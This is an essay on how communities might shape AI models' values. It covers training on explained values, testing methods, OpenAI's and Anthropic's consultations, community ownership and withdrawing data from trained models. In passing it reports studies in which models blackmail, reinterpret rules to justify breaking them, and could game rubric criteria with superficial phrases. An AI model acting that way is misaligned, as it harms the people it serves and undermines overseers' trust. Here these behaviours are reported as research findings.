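The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This reduced harmful choices as much as the best training on dilemmas like those in the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also behaved better in a broader audit of other situations. Training on the test-like dilemmas had improved the test score but not the results of audits unlike the training. A developer who used only the test dilemmas would have thought both methods worked.

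The quality of the examples mattered too. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the trained model took the harmful option 19 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

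Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly why reasons matter. They wanted two copies of a small Llama model to learn different values from the same choices about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before showing the models those choices, they trained one copy on documents that attributed them to a belief in affordable goods, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. The first model then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political and economic questions.

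A written explanation might therefore help a model to tell the hill town from the harbour town. To test this, a developer could train two models on the same rejections of care homes, but give each model a different explanation for them. One explanation would be family responsibility, and the other would be an older woman's role in her house. The developer could then see whether the models gave different advice about moving into a daughter's flat. Nobody in these studies has tried this with a real community's values.

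Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding a set of five rules about how an AI agent should behave, adding either explanations or more detailed sub-rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations worked better at preventing a model from reinterpreting a rule to justify breaking it. In one model, this reinterpretation fell from 20 per cent of cases to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with sub-rules.

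These successes don't show that training on values usually carries over. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from an Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Almost everyone also agrees that blackmail is wrong, and a model may be less able to apply a value that conflicts with much of the text it originally learned from, or that a community applies only in some families.

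### What a credible test would contain

Suppose the harbour town's constitution explains that an older woman's standing depends on receiving guests in her own house, and a developer trains a model on it. Asking the model whether it respects this would prove little. Kutasov and colleagues found that a trained model answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. The test should use concrete cases, such as a daughter who writes that her mother keeps falling and asks whether her mother should move in with her.

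Some of these cases should be unlike any in the training data. If the training examples were all about care homes, the test could include a long hospital stay, a lodger or the sale of the house. It should also include cases where the value doesn't apply, such as a mother who has always hated visitors. If the model recommends staying in the house to her as well, it has learned to repeat that advice without considering whether the value applies.

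Each case needs several wordings, in different tones and in the languages that residents use. The developer should report how much the advice varies between wordings, and count the training as a success only if it changes the advice clearly more than rewording does. Ten wordings of one case don't count as ten independent cases. If judges preferred the trained model in 60 of 100 independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 50 to 70 per cent. With 240 of 400, the range would narrow to 55 to 65 per cent.

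The judges should be residents, including older women and the daughters who care for them, and they shouldn't know which model wrote which reply. They could first say whether the town's understanding of the house matters in the case, then whether each reply takes it into account, with "no difference" allowed as an answer. A rubric written with the community could extend their judgements to more replies, once the developer had checked it against judgements that weren't used to write it. The developer should also publish the pass mark and the cases that will count before seeing any results, following Khan and colleagues' recommendation that researchers register such tests in advance.

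The developer needs to compare the trained model with the original, but that comparison isn't enough, because any extra training on family care might improve the advice. A second model, trained in the same way on the hill town's constitution, would be a better control. If the harbour town's judges liked both trained models equally, the developer would have improved the chatbot's advice without teaching it anything specific to the harbour town.

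## Who controls the input and who can change it

If the harbour town's judges find that a trained chatbot still sends mothers to their daughters' flats, they need a way to make the developer fix it. Recent consultations by OpenAI and Anthropic show how much control participants get in practice.

### From a participant's ranking to a company's rule

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could give their reasons in their own language. Each person saw between 5 and 20 invented requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four possible replies to each. They ranked the replies, explained their choices, and both rated and wrote criteria for a good reply, but they didn't read the Model Spec itself.

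OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, they agreed on about five of the six pairs in each set of four. They largely agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

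The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the text matches people's views. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. This training may sometimes have led it to agree with participants even where the Model Spec was vague.

The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the text, and kept those that made the ranking model agree more with the participants. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, as the automated method did not, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. However,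 this method would not scale to a million participants, because one researcher could not read all their answers.

Suppose a participant ranked a reply about sharing care with her brother above one that compared care homes. The automated method might propose the rule "ask about relatives before discussing care homes" and keep it because it raises agreement. But she may only have disliked the second reply's brisk tone. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with participants, so she would have had no chance to correct the mistake.

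The proposals then went to internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the study couldn't reveal. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, reproduces some of the results:

| Subject | What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: the rule now covers any topic, including a particular politician or party |
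| Political content tailored to its recipients | More of it, according to many participants | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission, according to a large share of participants | Postponed until further research and product work |

The adopted change mainly removed an ambiguity in the old text, which allowed "general" persuasive content without making clear whether "general" described the audience or the subject. On erotica, participants agreed with a position OpenAI already held in principle, and the company still postponed acting on it. Participants could therefore help clarify a rule but couldn't make OpenAI change one. The company deserves some credit for publishing its refusals, because outsiders can judge its reasons.

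### What OpenAI did next

In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria that participants had rated and written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this dataset. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, including many that contradict one another. For each request, the core version usually keeps the four highest-rated criteria that are compatible with each other.

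Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In the full version, a reply earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. Everyone who saw a request rated six ready-made criteria, but only the author rated a criterion that a participant added. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average earns 10 points, while a criterion that one participant adds and rates 5 earns 5 points. Some difference is reasonable, because one person's opinion is weaker evidence than 16 people's. But the other 15 had no chance to rate her criterion, and the formula treats their missing ratings as a lack of support.

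Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In one request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, a reply earns credit for keeping a neutral tone and for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The second criterion isn't neutral between the beliefs the parent might hold, though many people would defend it. Someone who reads only the core version wouldn't know who had objected.

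The researchers went back to the public and asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, to rank new replies to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60 per cent of the time, so the criteria reflect some of what people want. However, the returning participants again acted as raters and didn't vote on the changes that OpenAI had drawn from their earlier answers.

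In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. Public feedback is one of several sources of changes to the Spec, alongside problems that staff find, new safety policies and new products.

### Anthropic's conversations with religious groups

Anthropic has recently relied on conversation instead of rankings. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its talks with clergy, academics and ethics specialists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes the talks "might inform" Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviour it tests. It mentions no votes or weights and doesn't promise to adopt anything.

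Anthropic says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition, and is more interested in how good character forms. One experiment came from a discussion with scholars of neuroscience and character formation about how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and Claude used it just before consequential actions. Rates of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, although pausing to use the tool may have helped as much as the reminder. The discussion clearly led to a change in a model, but the idea concerned how a model keeps to its values and didn't address which values it should have.

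Outsiders can see little of the rest. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report based partly on interviews with 20 religious and philosophical thinkers, describes private meetings with dozens of scholars. Many had to sign agreements not to reveal unpublished research, so they may be unable to fully explain to a congregation what they said on its behalf. Anthropic also used the meetings to raise the possibility that AI is conscious, and some participants thought the company was quite concerned with protecting Claude.

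Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended one meeting, was impressed by how seriously Anthropic engaged with religion, according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). The anthropologist Webb Keane is more worried about the general approach, arguing that treating religion as a source of extractable principles favours scriptural traditions and distorts faiths that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. For example, a family might want a grandmother to stay at home because she tends the household shrine, even if no text in their tradition mentions care homes. Keane's objection applies even more strongly to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's suggestion that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, because averaging moral views requires first separating them from the practices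 around them.

| | OpenAI's project | Anthropic's dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | About 1,000 individuals from 19 countries, all able to read English | Scholars, clergy and other experts from more than 15 groups that the company doesn't list |
| Traceability | Public data, published reasons for some decisions, and an archive of the rules | A published constitution and one described experiment, but many confidential discussions |
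| Power to refuse | The company can reject a proposal; participants cannot | The company can ignore advice; participants cannot block a change |

OpenAI's process is easier to check than Anthropic's because OpenAI keeps a public archive of Model Spec versions from February 2025 onwards, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a consultation. Anthropic's process gives participants more room to explain what a practice means, which they can't do by ranking four ready-made replies. But a Sikh scholar at an Anthropic meeting has no more power over the final text than a Kenyan who ranked replies for OpenAI.

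### The case for community control

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, wants communities to have more than a consultative role. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tang argues that a few companies now choose the training data, set the objectives and decide what counts as aligned, while the people most affected have almost no say. Societies have different histories and priorities, so Tang thinks no small group can make these judgements for all of them. Tang compares this with social media in the 2010s, when central teams wrote global moderation rules and failed to stop disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar.

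Tang's main example of an alternative is Taiwan's response to scam advertisements that used AI-generated images of celebrities. In 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages at random, asking citizens what to do. A group of 447 people, chosen to resemble the population, deliberated in groups of ten. New laws won unanimous support in parliament within months, and Tang reports that the scam advertisements had disappeared by 2025.

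The example shows that ordinary people can quickly produce workable policy on a technical subject, though Tang is not a neutral source. It is weaker evidence about setting a model's values, because almost everyone opposes fraud, while people in the same family disagree about care homes. The assembly also had a parliament that could turn its ideas into law, whereas nobody could require OpenAI to act on what the participants in its study said.

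A community can avoid that problem by running its own system. In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green propose many small AI systems, each of which a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off". They suggest using these systems in places such as care homes, classrooms and councils. In the harbour town, an association of older women could run a chatbot for families, write its instructions and replace it if its advice got worse.

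Tang and Green acknowledge that local ownership doesn't guarantee local control. The association might depend on one volunteer who understands the software, or on a base model whose behaviour it can't change. They also present their project as a complement to the large developers' work, which is realistic because most daughters will probably ask the chatbot already on their phone.

Indigenous data governance starts from the claim that a people has authority over its knowledge wherever it is stored. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in response to the open-data movement, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. Outsiders have often taken Indigenous peoples' knowledge without permission, so openness has a different meaning for them. A community with authority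 to control its data may withhold knowledge, attach conditions to its use or withdraw it later.

OpenAI took almost the opposite approach, releasing the participants' data for others to use and dedicating the Model Spec to the public domain. This helps outsiders scrutinise the work, and a survey participant may not object. But suppose the harbour town's older women settle family quarrels by a method they teach only to their successors. If they explained it in a consultation like OpenAI's, anyone could copy it. Under the CARE principles, they could let the town's own chatbot direct people to them without describing the method, or decide that no chatbot should mention it.

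### The developers' case for the last word

Participants in a study can't see every risk. Someone who reads one tailored political message may find it useful, but can't see what happens when a campaign sends a different message to each of ten million voters. OpenAI also notes that participants judged behaviours in isolation, for instance rating erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. A company that adopted every popular proposal would therefore be careless.

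This supports a power to refuse, but it doesn't justify leaving participants out of the decision. OpenAI could have described the risk of political targeting and asked the same people again. Some might have changed their minds, and the rest would have answered the question the company was actually deciding. OpenAI itself calls for methods that give people more context and time.

A general-purpose chatbot also serves many communities. If the hill town and the harbour town could both edit its shared default, each would change the advice the other receives. OpenAI argues that defaults make a model's behaviour predictable for large numbers of people. Its hierarchy of instructions already solves part of the problem, since a local service can override most defaults. The harbour town could control its own service while OpenAI kept control of the rules on weapons. The two towns would still disagree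 about the default for a user who gives no location and uses no local service, and no single community has a good claim to control it.

Developers can also protect people from their own communities. Suppose a council votes that its chatbot must never mention care homes to daughters. A developer that refused would help a woman exhausted from caring for a parent without her brothers' help. The same power to refuse would let the developer reject a harmless rule because it was expensive to implement. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the developer publishes the proposal and its reason for refusing.

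Safety is therefore a good reason to let one party veto dangerous behaviour, but not to let that party decide alone whether a chatbot should begin with the family or the care home.

### When an input becomes official

Companies can use consultation as cover for decisions they would have made anyway. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, discuss "participation-washing", in which a project looks inclusive but gives communities no real influence. They point out that Anthropic's later models adopted only one of the principles that the American public contributed to the Collective Constitutional AI experiment. That doesn't prove bad faith, because the project was research and a company may learn from a text without adopting it. A consultation's influence would be easier to judge if companies stated in advance which decisions it could change and what result would change them.

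Even sincere consultation can distort what people say. Peter and Devlin cite research showing that paid annotators often put what they think the client wants ahead of their own views. Hiring annotators from more countries won't fully solve this if they are all trying to please the same company.

Leaders may also speak for people who disagree with them. A cleric can accurately explain a tradition's teaching about parents without knowing how daughters handle it in practice, or while disapproving of how they handle it. Community control can make this worse, because an official body that can withhold knowledge from a company can also silence its own members. A community's record should therefore include dissenting accounts, and members should be able to submit them without going through the leadership. Some dissenters will need anonymity, which makes it harder to check that they belong to the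 community.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that if developers trained models towards their scores, the models could learn to write long replies that meet each criterion only superficially. In their example, one version of GPT-5 met two of the four criteria on the parent's request. Another met all four with a much longer reply, which included the words "I love you no matter what" and a set of short scripts. The longer reply may well be better, but a model could learn to add such phrases to every answer about families. If "shows respect for older people" became a criterion in the harbour town, a model could most easily satisfy it by adding a respectful opening sentence to otherwise unchanged advice.

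Official records can also hold back a changing culture. Peter and Devlin stress that cultures change through debate within communities. If the harbour town's chatbot tells every family that an older woman's standing depends on her house, younger residents may come to treat this as a rule, even though their grandmothers often made exceptions. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing residents who often ask the chatbot about family matters with similar residents who don't, although people who choose to use it may differ in other ways.

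### Review, appeal and expiry

Suppose the harbour town's chatbot has the rule "before suggesting a move, ask whether she could still receive guests". To review it properly, residents would need to know which discussions it came from, who disagreed, who chose the wording, and which versions of the model were trained on it. They would also need test cases linked to the rule. OpenAI already publishes test prompts labelled with the part of the Model Spec they test.

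Reviews need scheduled dates, but some events should trigger a review early. For example, if the town opened a care home with a large sitting room for visitors, the link between a woman's house and her role might weaken within months.

Appeals are about particular people. A daughter might complain that the chatbot recommended a move without asking about guests. In that case the rule is fine and the developer has to correct the model. If she complains instead that the rule ignores women who dislike visitors, the developer has to reconsider the rule's wording and perhaps collect new evidence. She first needs to know whether the behaviour was a bug or intended, and OpenAI argues that publishing a model's intended behaviour helps people tell the difference.

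Tang describes prototypes in which a model cites the clause that guided its reply. This would make appeals easier if the developer checks the citations. A model can cite a plausible clause that had little effect on its answer. Someone who did not write the rule should decide the appeal, by a deadline and with written reasons. That person also needs the power to suspend a rule, because otherwise the daughter could win her appeal and get the same advice the next day.

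A town could decide that each rule lapses after three years unless residents renew it, so that no rule lasts simply because nobody reviewed it. When a rule lapses, the chatbot goes back to the developer's default, which isn't neutral and may suit the town even less than the outdated rule. The developer should therefore warn residents well before a rule expires and show them how the chatbot's advice would change. If too few people take part in the renewal, the rule could stay in place briefly, with a notice that it is out of date.

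### Whether a trained model can honour a withdrawal

How completely a developer can withdraw a community's input depends on where the input went.

| Where the input is | How to withdraw it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or documents that the model reads at the time of use | Delete the text | Saved conversations and copies |
| A separate add-on trained for the community | Delete the add-on | Other models that learned from its replies |
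| The main model's training data | Remove the data and retrain from a point before the model saw it | Earlier versions still in use, and models trained on their replies |
| A public dataset or a downloadable model | Stop distributing it and ask users to delete it | Any copy that someone keeps |

Deleting an instruction takes effect in the next conversation, but deleting a rule from a constitution doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Training on the rule adjusted the model's internal numbers, or weights. Those adjustments are mixed with everything else the model learned, so the rule isn't stored in one place where it could be erased.

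Retraining is the most reliable remedy. Developers usually add evidence about values late in training, so they could return to a saved version from before that stage and repeat every later step, rather than start from scratch. Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to reduce the influence of particular data. This takes less computation than retraining, but it is difficult to prove that the influence has gone. A model may stop describing a practice when asked about it directly but still use what it learned about the practice when giving advice.

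A developer that expects withdrawals could leave the main model unchanged and put the harbour town's training in a small add-on file that adjusts the model's behaviour. Removing the file would restore the original model exactly. The developer would also have to keep replies generated with the add-on out of the training data for future models, or the town's input would influence those models too.

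Even a perfect deletion removes only what the community supplied. If a travel writer had described the harbour town's customs online, the model might still be able to describe them. The town could reasonably ask the developer to stop presenting such descriptions as the town's own account, but it would need a different argument for asking that the model not mention the customs at all.

Residents may also disagree about withdrawing. If the older women want their account removed and their daughters have come to rely on the chatbot's advice, the developer needs to know whose decision it is. The town should settle that when it first agrees to take part, because afterwards each side will favour the procedure that gives it the result it wants. The agreement should also state plainly what the developer can't undo. Someone who knows that a public dataset can never be fully recalled may choose to contribute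 an instruction instead, or nothing.
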